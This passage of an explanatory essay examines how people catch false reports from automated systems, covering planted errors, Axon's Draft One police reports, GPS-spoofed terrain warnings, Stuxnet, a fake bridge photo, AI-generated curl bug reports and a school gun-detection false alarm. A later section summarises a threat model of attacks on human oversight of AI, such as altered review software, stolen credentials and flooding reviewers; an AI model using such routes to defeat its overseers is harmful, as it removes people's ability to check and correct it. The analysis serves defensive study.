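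People seem to miss rare targets largely because they become more willing to answer "nothing there". They may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible, because the best threshold rises as targets become rarer. But missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, so an airport doesn't want its screeners to become very reluctant to raise an alarm.

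A person who checks a machine's reports is searching for errors, and judging a report correct is like answering "nothing there" in the earlier studies. They should therefore miss a larger share of the errors as the machine improves and errors become rarer. This is an inference, because those studies concerned weapons, tumours and road hazards, not mistakes in a machine's reports. The closest evidence on machines is the finding, described earlier, that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid. Complacency could also explain that finding, since a person who has stopped checking will miss errors whatever their threshold for calling a report wrong.

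Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. It persisted when researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, showed half of the items at a time, or made people wait before answering. Having two people search each image reduced the effect in one study but not in another. Taylor and colleagues eliminated it by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But with this method people pick an item in every image, even when there is no target. When other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

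Wolfe and colleagues had more success with a method that resembles planting errors. During a search for rare guns and knives, they inserted a short run of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told people after each one whether they had been right. This reduced the effect in the ordinary images, where weapons remained rare and people got no feedback.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. They often spend only about six seconds on an image (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). They then clear the bag or reject it, and a rejection usually leads to a hand search.

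Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which gives screeners fake weapons to find. The system has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. When a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software may pick one of these images, choose a position and angle for it, and blend it into the image of the bag, matching its colour and brightness to whatever it overlaps. The screener sees a single image and judges it like any other bag. The system then reveals that the weapon was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

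The screener's score is the hit rate, the share of fictional weapons caught. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. A screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect hit rate, so an airport also needs to track how many harmless bags each screener sends for a search.

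The system may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways. The performance data are also classified, so it is hard for outsiders to study which settings work best.

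The system works as intended only if the fictional weapons look real. Otherwise, screeners can learn to spot the software's mistakes instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners about how they recognized the fictional images. Some described weapons in impossible positions, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or weapons at odd angles to everything around them. Others mentioned weapons placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

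The researchers then asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images that the system had produced there. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

| | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Weapon in an impossible position or badly aligned | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% |
| At least one of these problems | 34% |
| At least one, weapon added to loose items in a tray | 65% |
| At least one, weapon added to a bag or suitcase | 8% |

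Screeners probably notice less at work than these figures suggest. The raters had just spent an hour learning what to look for, and they had no passengers waiting. When the researchers asked only whether an image looked artificial in general, the raters said yes for 14 per cent of the images.

Unrealistic images also can't account for most of the screeners' success. The average hit rate at this airport was 88 per cent. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82 per cent of the others. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system serves its purpose but airports should reduce the number of unrealistic images. Judging by the table, an easy first step would be to add fewer weapons to loose items in trays.

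### Four experiments with letters

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets, which they call probes, help people find real ones. In all four experiments, students looked for a letter among similar shapes and pressed a button to say whether it was there. Each student did one block with planted targets and one without. The researchers scored only the images without planted targets.

In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. Each block had 250 ordinary images, 25 of which contained a T. One group got a run of 50 extra images halfway through a block, half of them with a T, as in the study by Wolfe and colleagues. The other group got 50 extra images, called probes, scattered through the block, all with a T. After each extra image, a message told the student whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T. Both methods helped students find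 more Ts in the ordinary images, and neither was significantly better than the other. Students very rarely reported a T that wasn't there. They took slightly longer to answer that there was no T, at 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the probes. Its 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the probes contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of machine errors, a reviewer who sees many planted date errors may get no better at noticing an invented injury.

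The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. Thirty-two students searched larger displays of 24 letters, and four in five probes contained the same letter. With probes, students found 75.6 per cent of the targets in the ordinary images, and 68.0 per cent without. But they did not search more thoroughly. Before answering that there was no target, they looked at an average of 16.8 letters with probes and 16.5 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

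The students did change where they looked. Early in each search, they favoured letters that resembled the common probe. As a result, they missed the target without ever looking at it in 12.5 per cent of images that had one, down from 17.8 per cent. They were about as likely as before to look straight at a target and fail to recognise it. The probes therefore seem to have directed the students' attention more than they raised their general alertness. Becker and colleagues don't rule out that more thorough searching also plays a part, since students in the other three experiments took longer over images without a target.

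In the fourth experiment, 81 students saw the same mix of probes, but only about half the students received feedback. For the others, nothing distinguished a probe from an ordinary image. Across both groups, detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent, and the benefit did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making people expect the target more often.

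The group with feedback found more targets overall (75.1 against 68.0 per cent). But they received feedback only in the block with probes, and their advantage was not significantly larger there, so these students may have been better at the task anyway. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a person who misses a probe and is never told has no reason to expect more targets.

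These results are consistent, but an employer can't easily copy the method. In the first experiment, the probes raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 reports a month and five are wrong. The employer would have to plant about 330 errors to make a quarter of the reports wrong. Planting a more manageable 20 would raise the share from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent, and we can't tell from the experiments whether such a small change would help.

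Planted errors might also make people reject more true reports, because a reviewer who sees many errors may come to expect more than the machine really makes. The students hardly ever raised false alarms, but an L is easy to tell from a T once you look at it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that harder searches could produce more false alarms. An ambiguous alert is harder to judge, more like a faint shadow on a radiologist's scan.

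### Trainees who see the machine fail

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others practised with an aid that was always right. The researchers then recorded how much of the necessary information participants looked at to verify each diagnosis.

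Participants who had seen the aid fail checked more of this information, though the training did not eliminate complacency. Some still made commission errors, following the aid when it later gave a false diagnosis, and they tended to be those who had checked little. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it is better evidence that the training increased checking than that it prevented wrong decisions. The life-support experiments described earlier also suggest that checking more may not be enough.

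It is also uncertain how long the benefit of such training lasts. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to be more careful for only a short time after a visible failure, though that result comes from very few people. If caution does fade that quickly, an employer would need to repeat the failures during ordinary work, which favors planting errors over holding a single training session.

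### A flying squirrel in a police report

Axon, an American company that makes body cameras, sells police departments a tool called Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts the police report, which the officer edits and approves. Hundreds of US departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). In a trial in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10 per cent of the narrative themselves, so a busy officer could be tempted to approve the rest without reading it.

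Axon offers an optional safeguard that inserts absurd sentences into AI-drafted police reports for the officer to remove. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes police use of these tools. He reports that Axon's chief executive conceded that the feedback was "not-great" and that most agencies said they wouldn't use the setting.

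The setting still existed in May 2026. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview. The officer then can't copy or submit the text until the errors are gone. Some organisations have turned the setting on, according to the guide. The chief executive's remark is at least two years old, so the share of agencies that decline the setting may have changed. Departments can also require officers to edit a minimum amount of text, although an officer could meet that requirement by rewording sentences without checking them.

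Removing an absurd sentence shows that an officer has read that part of the draft, but not that the officer has compared it with what happened. Fradella and White describe an error from a test of Draft One on a past case, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft claimed that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. An officer who reviewed the footage found that the woman had said there were no threats. An officer can tell that a sentence about a flying squirrel is false without opening the footage, but the invented threat looks like an ordinary line in a police report, and an officer would need the footage or a good memory of the conversation to know that it was false.

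Sometimes the software's own errors are as absurd as the planted ones. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up audio from the film *The Princess and the Frog*. The officer who edited the draft caught the error, as Sims recounts in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*. In a department that used the absurd-sentence setting, an officer might have assumed the frog was planted, deleted it and never reported that the software had mistaken a film for real events.

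A department could learn more by studying the software's real mistakes. The digital-rights group EFF found in 2025 that Draft One did not save its original drafts, so nobody could tell afterwards what an officer had corrected. Axon's 2026 guide lists a report on the retention of original drafts. Where a department keeps them, an auditor could compare a sample with the footage and the submitted reports, then count how many errors the officers had caught. This would take much longer than checking for planted errors, but it would measure the officers' judgement on real ones.

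### What 16 out of 20 tells a manager

Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a reviewer's work over a month and the reviewer catches 16. The best simple estimate of the reviewer's catch rate is 80 per cent, but luck has a large effect on a sample of 20. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

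Here p is the observed share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 64 of 80 | 70% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

After 20 planted errors, the manager can't tell whether the reviewer misses about 8% of errors or 40%. Halving that range takes roughly four times as many planted errors.

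Comparisons between people are even less certain. If a second reviewer catches 12 of 20, the gap between the two reviewers may be due to chance. Two reviewers who each catch 70 per cent of errors in the long run would show a gap at least this large more than one time in five.

Pass marks have the same problem. Suppose an airport shows each screener 20 fictional weapons a month and sends anyone who scores below 80 per cent for retraining. A screener whose true hit rate is 88 per cent, the average in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, would fail about one month in 12 by chance. Over a year, this screener would have about a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once. The airport would do better to pool several months of results before deciding who needs retraining.

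A catch rate can also help a manager estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the reviewer found eight real errors in the same month. If the reviewer also catches 80 per cent of real errors, there were about ten, and two got through. The ends of the interval give totals of about nine and 14, so between one and six could have got through, and allowing for chance in how many the reviewer found would widen that range. These estimates hold only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewer catches only 40 per cent of real errors, there were about 20, and 12 got through.

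The catch rate leaves out true reports that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend also scoring people on clean (error-free) cases and combining the two results into d′, the measure of discrimination used in several experiments above. In their example, a reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the clean cases, which gives a d′ of about 1.65. With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error is about 0.25. Adding 300 clean cases lowers it to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases. A manager who can plant only a few false reports can still improve the estimate by adding clean cases, though somebody must first verify that they are clean.

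Gan and Gan also suggest testing the same people with and without their automated aid, then scoring the aid alone on the same cases. If people with the aid do worse than they should be able to by combining their own judgment with the aid's output, this may be because they are deferring to it.

### Safe plants are poor tests

A planted error should be hard enough to test the reviewer's judgement. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, and its method could also work for people. The researchers inserted subtle, clear and blatant errors of several types into copies of each paper, and left one copy unchanged to count false positives. A police department could do the same with its drafts, using an invented threat as the subtle error, a wrong street name as the clear one and a flying squirrel as the blatant one. This would show whether officers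 were checking the drafts or only reading them.

But a department has good reason not to plant an invented threat in a live police report. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, often with the police report as the main account of what happened, so if nobody removed the invented threat, it could help convict someone. Planting the flying squirrel is safe because nobody would believe it, but that also makes it a poor test.

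A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors will miss about four of every 20 planted ones, so whoever plants realistic errors can't depend on the reviewer to remove them. Threat image projection handles this well, because the system keeps track of which weapons are fictional and reveals each one as soon as the screener has decided. Draft One blocks a report that still contains an inserted error, but software safeguards can fail too. EFF reports that, at least three times, a bug let officers get round the protections against submitting unread reports, though it doesn't say whether the inserted errors were among those protections. An extreme example of test material ending up in the wrong place is the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979.

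Using copies of old cases, as in the Australian test of Draft One, avoids this danger. But people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

Planted errors also take time from real work. A fake weapon takes up only a few seconds of a screener's time, but a planted cardiac alarm could send a nurse to the wrong bedside while another patient needs help, so hospitals should use such alarms only in a simulator.

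The loss of trust is harder to measure. If a reviewer is given 20 planted errors and five real ones in a month, and all are equally easy to find, about four out of five errors the reviewer finds will be planted. A reviewer who gets used to this may correctly reject a real error but not bother to report that the machine is malfunctioning. Planted alarms may also create a cry-wolf effect, in which an operator who suspects a drill responds slowly to a real emergency. Revealing each planted report immediately should help, because people then know that any other error is real.

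### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error planted. Becker and colleagues' second experiment suggests that any improvement in detection may also be limited to those kinds. An employer who wants to prepare people for a machine's mistakes therefore has to know what kinds of mistakes it makes, and these may change when the manufacturer updates the software.

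People who invent errors may think more readily of things to add than of things to leave out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. Without those seven, every system would have scored higher. Because the reviewers were machines, the result can't show how well people notice omissions. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

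Omissions matter in police reports too. Draft One works from a transcript, so its drafts leave out whatever nobody said aloud, and Axon tells officers to add their own observations. An officer can remove every absurd statement inserted in a draft and still submit a report that omits a bruise. To test for this, an auditor would have to delete a true detail from a draft and see whether the officer put it back.

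The best source of new false reports to plant is the record of errors that have already fooled someone. A department that found an invented threat in one draft could add similar ones to its training cases. The collection would still lag behind the machine's newest mistakes, and an attacker would have good reason to choose an error that wasn't in it.

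## What changes when an attacker makes the report false?

An attacker can wait until the operator is busy to send a false report, whereas accidental errors happen regardless of what the operator is doing. The attacker can also choose the kind of false report that people are worst at catching and falsify the evidence they would use to check it.

A reviewer's average catch rate may not predict how well they catch an attacker's false reports, because the attacker can choose which kind to send. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of one kind of false report and 40 per cent of another. If nine in ten accidental errors are of the first kind, the reviewer catches about 90 per cent overall. An attacker who sends only the second kind cuts that to 40 per cent, even though the reviewer is working as well as before. Agreement between two sources is also less reassuring, because the attacker may have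 falsified both.

Attackers can exploit both people's trust in alarms and their fatigue with them, and a remedy for fatigue may create another weakness. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarines that would hold back low-value cybersecurity alerts when the crew is busy. It would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of vessels nearby. They leave out some signals, including how fast the displays change, partly because an attacker could influence them. But the estimate still includes the volume of alerts, so an attacker who set off many might cause the system to hide some. The system would also interrupt the crew more readily when outside connections are open, which should limit the danger, but nobody has tested it.

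### False terrain warnings in airliners

Airliners carry a system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and issues a "PULL UP" alert if it predicts a collision. Its forward-looking function depends on satellite navigation such as GPS. Near several conflict zones, people transmit counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing), which can make passing aircraft calculate a false position. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, warns that spoofing has produced false "PULL UP" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing.

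Some crews responded by climbing steeply without telling air traffic control. The aircraft gives terrain warnings priority over traffic warnings, so a crew that obeys a false terrain warning may climb towards another aircraft with less protection than usual.

OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, estimates that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day that summer, up from 300 in the first half of the year. Controllers at one centre filed 2,021 reports of satellite interference between January and July 2024 and classified 595 of them as spoofing. They recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs. These counts cover only reported cases, and the summary doesn't match each climb to a warning.

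According to OPSGROUP, false warnings are now so common that crews treat terrain warnings with suspicion and react late. This would be the cry-wolf effect in a system that has prevented many crashes. However, the evidence comes from crew reports, a survey and participants' judgement, and nobody timed pilots' reactions. OPSGROUP also worries that crews will take genuine warnings less seriously, especially those from the system's older, basic functions. Spoofing is least likely to falsify those basic warnings because they use a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, without satellites.

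The workgroup found no case of anyone targeting a civilian aircraft. With few exceptions, states did the spoofing as part of regional conflicts, and the false warnings were a side effect. These crews have therefore faced deliberate interference, but not an opponent who times it to endanger them.

Regulators give more advice about recognising spoofing than about what to do when the warning sounds. EASA's 2026 bulletin recommends that crews check their position against navigation aids that don't use satellites, compare satellite time with other clocks, listen closely to air traffic control and report anything irregular. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* describes similar American advice, which also includes filing a written report after landing. EASA's recommendations are not mandatory and contain no general rule on whether to obey a suspect "PULL UP".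 They refer crews to the manufacturer's instructions for their type of aircraft, which OPSGROUP found strict in some cases but incomplete.

According to FAA slides, the pilot must either ignore the alerts or follow the required checklists and carry out the mandatory manoeuvres, and nobody can mute or turn down the spoken warnings.

Whether a crew should obey a terrain warning depends on where the aircraft is, so a single rule for all phases of flight would be dangerous in at least one of them. At 35,000 feet the aircraft is higher than any mountain, and its pressure altimeter works without satellites, so the crew can tell that the warning is false. Obeying it would also be risky, because an airliner has little spare speed at that height and passengers may not be wearing seat belts. Some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed had dropped rapidly into the danger range. During an approach through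 cloud near hills, the same warning could easily be true, and the crew might have only seconds to respond.

After an aircraft leaves the spoofed area, its satellite receiver can appear to have recovered while it still holds false data. The crew may therefore get a false warning when they land hours later at an airport with no spoofing.

### Stuxnet and the missing alarm

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, made a plant look healthy while damaging it. The worm interfered with the controllers of gas centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis of the code by industrial security specialist Ralph Langner, describes one version of the attack in which operators saw recordings of earlier, normal readings while the worm put the machines under stress.

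Watching the screens more carefully would not have helped, because an operator who checked the pressure every minute would have seen a normal value each time. Advice on complacency depends on the raw readings being accurate, so that the operator only has to look at them, as Skitka's students could.

A later version of the worm changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner pointed out that experienced staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. The worm couldn't alter the sound because it came directly from the machines and didn't pass through the controllers.

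The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The timing is consistent with the Stuxnet attack, but this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, so we can't tell from the estimate how many Stuxnet destroyed. Langner thinks the attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary unreliability, so that engineers would waste time searching for a fault in their own design.

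### Can operators tell an attack from a fault?

The closest experiments took place in flight simulators. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on the terrain warning system, the collision-avoidance system and the instrument landing system while 30 airline pilots flew. The pilots broke off approaches, made unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres and diverted to other airports. Their workload rose, and they trusted the affected system less. The researchers report that 38 per cent eventually ignored the attacked system or switched it off.

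Switching off a system that keeps giving false warnings is understandable, and may be the safest choice for the next few minutes, but it also removes protection against hitting a mountain or another aircraft. An attacker could remove that protection without the pilot ever believing a false report.

*Are Pilots Prepared for a Cyber-Attack?* (2018), an exploratory simulator study by Gontar and colleagues, compared pilots who experienced an attack with pilots who didn't. Those under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust, and they looked less at their basic flying instruments. Warning pilots that an attack was possible seemed to reduce several of these effects.

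Both experiments show that attacks disrupt pilots' work, but neither shows whether pilots can tell an attack from a fault. To find out, researchers would have to give people a mixture of attacks and faults with similar symptoms and score how well they told them apart. They would also need to measure whether a warning about attacks made people blame attackers for ordinary faults.

No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming, which blocks the satellite signal, from spoofing, which fakes it, and each can produce effects that look like the other's. EASA's bulletin therefore treats both as suspected causes and bases much of its advice on what the crew can observe. This is sensible at first, because a crew that doubts its position needs another way to navigate whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the crew chooses a backup. After a simple receiver failure, a second satellite receiver may be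 a good one, but under spoofing it will probably give the same false position.

### The bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, people across Lancashire felt a 3.3-magnitude earthquake. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly in ruins. Luck reports for LBC that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at about 12.30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge. Inspectors found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

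News reports called the picture a suspected AI fake. According to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note the law firm CMS published two weeks later, the picture's origin was still unverified and nobody had opened a formal investigation. Whoever made it may have meant to stop trains or only to attract attention. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) quotes Network Rail asking people to consider the impact before making or sharing such pictures, so Network Rail presumably believes that some people don't.

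The picture was more believable because people had just felt an earthquake. On an ordinary night, staff might have wondered why a structurally sound bridge would suddenly collapse.

In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, the rail minister explains that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public (Hendy, 2025). Its response teams can slow or stop trains and send staff to inspect, while others check drivers' reports, cameras and sensors on the structure. Staff therefore don't have to decide whether a picture is genuine before they act, which matters because good fakes are hard to recognise.

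Stopping the trains was a good decision even though the picture was false, because a train on a broken bridge would be far worse than a 90-minute stoppage. But a hoaxer can make another picture in minutes. If fakes arrived every night, Network Rail would either lose many hours of service or start ignoring such pictures, and perhaps miss one that showed real damage. A camera or sensor that could confirm within two minutes that the bridge was intact would make each fake much less disruptive, without anyone having to be more sceptical.

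### Imaginary flaws in curl

False reports can overwhelm their recipients even if nobody intends harm. Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and many other products contain it. In 2019 its developers started paying people who found security flaws in it. They later received long, confident reports, apparently written with AI, about flaws that didn't exist. Some described code that curl doesn't contain, which makes them fabricated anomalies in the strict sense. The senders may often have believed the reports or just hoped for a reward.

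Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of valid reports fell from more than 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025. Each report typically occupied three or four people on a small security team for between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spend an hour each on every report, finding one real flaw takes 20 hours of work when 15 per cent are valid and 60 when 5 per cent are.

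The team would have spent these same hours if an attacker had sent the reports to keep it busy. The developers can't ignore the reports, because a flaw in curl could expose millions of devices.

Stenberg first asked senders to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban those who sent worthless reports. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards. This reduced the incentive to send guesses, but it also ended payments to careful researchers, and the reward programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Rejecting all AI-assisted reports would also have been a mistake, because a list of problems that Joshua Rogers found with AI tools and sent in the autumn of 2025 led to about 50 corrections. Unlike the worthless reports, his list contained findings the developers could confirm in the code.

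### Defences that still work against an attacker

Some checks that catch accidental errors fail against an attacker who anticipates them. The defences in the table are harder to defeat, but each has drawbacks.

| Defence | Why it helps | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physically separate measurement | The attacker must also falsify a different physical signal | Extra equipment, upkeep and training |
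| Inspection on site | A person sees the thing itself | Delay, staff time and sometimes danger |
| Authenticated data | The recipient can detect forged or altered messages | New equipment and key management; a genuine sensor can still be wrong |
| Limits on submissions | One sender can't take up all the reviewers' time | Some true reports arrive late or never |
| Warning stays in force until disproved | An attacker can't cancel a true warning just by casting doubt on it | Every false warning causes a stoppage |

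Measurements that look independent often rely on the same source. EASA asks countries to keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems running, although satellites have made them seem redundant. It also asks airlines to make sure that the backup for a broken system doesn't rely on satellites. Controllers can guide an aircraft by radar, but some of their displays show a position that the aircraft has calculated from satellite signals and transmitted. Reading that position back to the pilot doesn't confirm it. The beacons may also depend on satellites, since OPSGROUP notes that inspectors might use GPS to check their accuracy.

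These backups take work as well as money. At the control centre described earlier, 382 aircraft needed radar guidance over seven months. A controller who steers several aircraft at once has less time to watch the others. EASA also tells airlines to plan for longer approaches and possible holding, which means carrying more fuel.

Authentication uses a cryptographic code to show who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. Europe's Galileo satellites now transmit authentication data, but a receiver has to be able to check it. Authentication can't show that a message is true. At Natanz, the plant's own compromised controllers sent the false readings and could have signed them correctly. Similarly, a picture of a staged scene would pass authentication if it came from an authenticated camera.

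Limits on submissions work best when they depend on evidence. A project could accept only a few unproven reports from each new sender but any number that include a working demonstration of the flaw. The sender can then do some of the checking once, instead of leaving it to three reviewers. This disadvantages people who notice something wrong but lack the skill to prove it. That drawback would be too great for reports of broken bridges, because a passer-by may be the first to see the damage and can't be expected to survey it.

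A rule that keeps a warning in force until somebody disproves it suits a railway because a stopped train is usually safe. The staff in Lancaster could hold the trains while they waited for an inspector. An airliner can't stop in the air, and climbing in response to a false terrain warning creates new dangers within seconds. The rule also lets a hoaxer cause a stoppage, so an organisation that adopts it needs a quick way to disprove warnings.

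### The reviewer as a target

An attacker who can't falsify the data convincingly may target the person who checks it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) examine this danger in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* using threat modelling, in which security engineers map a system and list the ways someone could attack each part. Their map includes the AI system, the people who oversee it, the software they use and the managers who instruct them.

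They start from four things an overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must understand the system well enough to notice a problem, have the power to intervene, remain in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. An attacker can undermine any of these. Altered data can mislead the overseer about what the machine is doing, and a blocked network can prevent the overseer from intervening. Threats can take away the overseer's freedom to act, and a bribe can change what the overseer wants. With a stolen password, an attacker can issue orders in the overseer's name, and the records will show that the overseer gave them.

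An attacker could also alter the software that helps people review reports. In one example, doctors use an AI system to diagnose eye disease from scans, and a separate program helps them check its output, for instance by highlighting the areas behind a diagnosis. If an attacker altered both, the highlighted areas could appear to confirm a false diagnosis. The doctors would need to examine the patient or take a scan on another machine.

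Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, monitoring for intruders, and training staff to recognise impostors and report threats or bribes. Their model is conceptual, so it can't show how common these attacks are or how well the measures work. It also treats flooding mainly as an attack on computers and networks. The curl team's network was working while the reports used up its members' time, so an organisation that follows the model should also protect its reviewers' attention.

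They also recommend red teams, independent groups that imitate attackers to find weaknesses. A red team can test combinations that ordinary planted errors leave out, such as a false alarm sent with a forged confirmation during a shift change. Organizers need a reliable way to stop the exercise, and staff need a way to confirm that the order to stop is genuine. Otherwise a real attacker could tell them that the alarm was only a drill.

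## What has to happen after someone decides that a report is false?

On the evening of 20 October 2025, the camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a student who appeared to be holding a gun. Officials looked at the pictures, saw no gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police still arrived. Officers with drawn guns detained four teenagers who were waiting for a lift home after football practice. They found a bag of Doritos but no gun.

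Most of the clock times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students*. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out |
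| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school (lawsuit) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

### Who knew, and who could decide

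According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that the object was a gun. Staff at Omnilert, which makes the system, then looked at the picture and forwarded it to the school system. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, later found that the position and angle of the student's hand, not just the bag, had set off the alert.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report. Only trained staff in the central safety department were supposed to confirm or cancel an alert. Everyone else, including the principal, received it "for awareness". This rule was not clear even to the district's spokesperson. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon* reports that she first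 said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, and later said that administrators were expected to deal directly with central security.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

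The students' lawyer gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation and asking whether she had the authority to do so. If she never saw the cancellation, the display needs to change, but if she saw it and disagreed, she needed a quick way to question it with the people who made it. The inspector general's findings support the view that she never saw it, but the principal's attempt to contact safety staff suggests that she also lacked a quick way to question the decision.

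The report may also have become more certain as people passed it on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica story, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, her doubt had been lost by the time officers set out to find a person with a weapon.

### From a decision to a correction

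The Kenwood officials took the first few steps of a correction quickly. The later steps went wrong or came too late.

| Step | What it requires | At Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Someone with authority judges the report false | Done by 7:06 |
| Record | The system stores the decision, who made it and why | The system showed the alert as cancelled |
| Cancel | The system stops treating the report as live | Done, but the picture and video could still be opened |
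| Reach everyone | Each person who saw the report hears that it was false | The system sent a notice, which the principal missed |
| Confirm receipt | Someone checks who has not acknowledged the notice | No published account mentions a follow-up call |
| Reverse actions | People call back whoever is already responding | Nobody recalled the officers |
| Repair the cause | Someone changes what allowed the error to spread | Retraining, and recommendations from the inspector general |

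Omnilert considered its role finished at a point near the top of this table. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*, a spokesperson says that the event was marked as resolved and the company's involvement "concluded at that point". However, marking an event as resolved in a database informs only the people who check its status.

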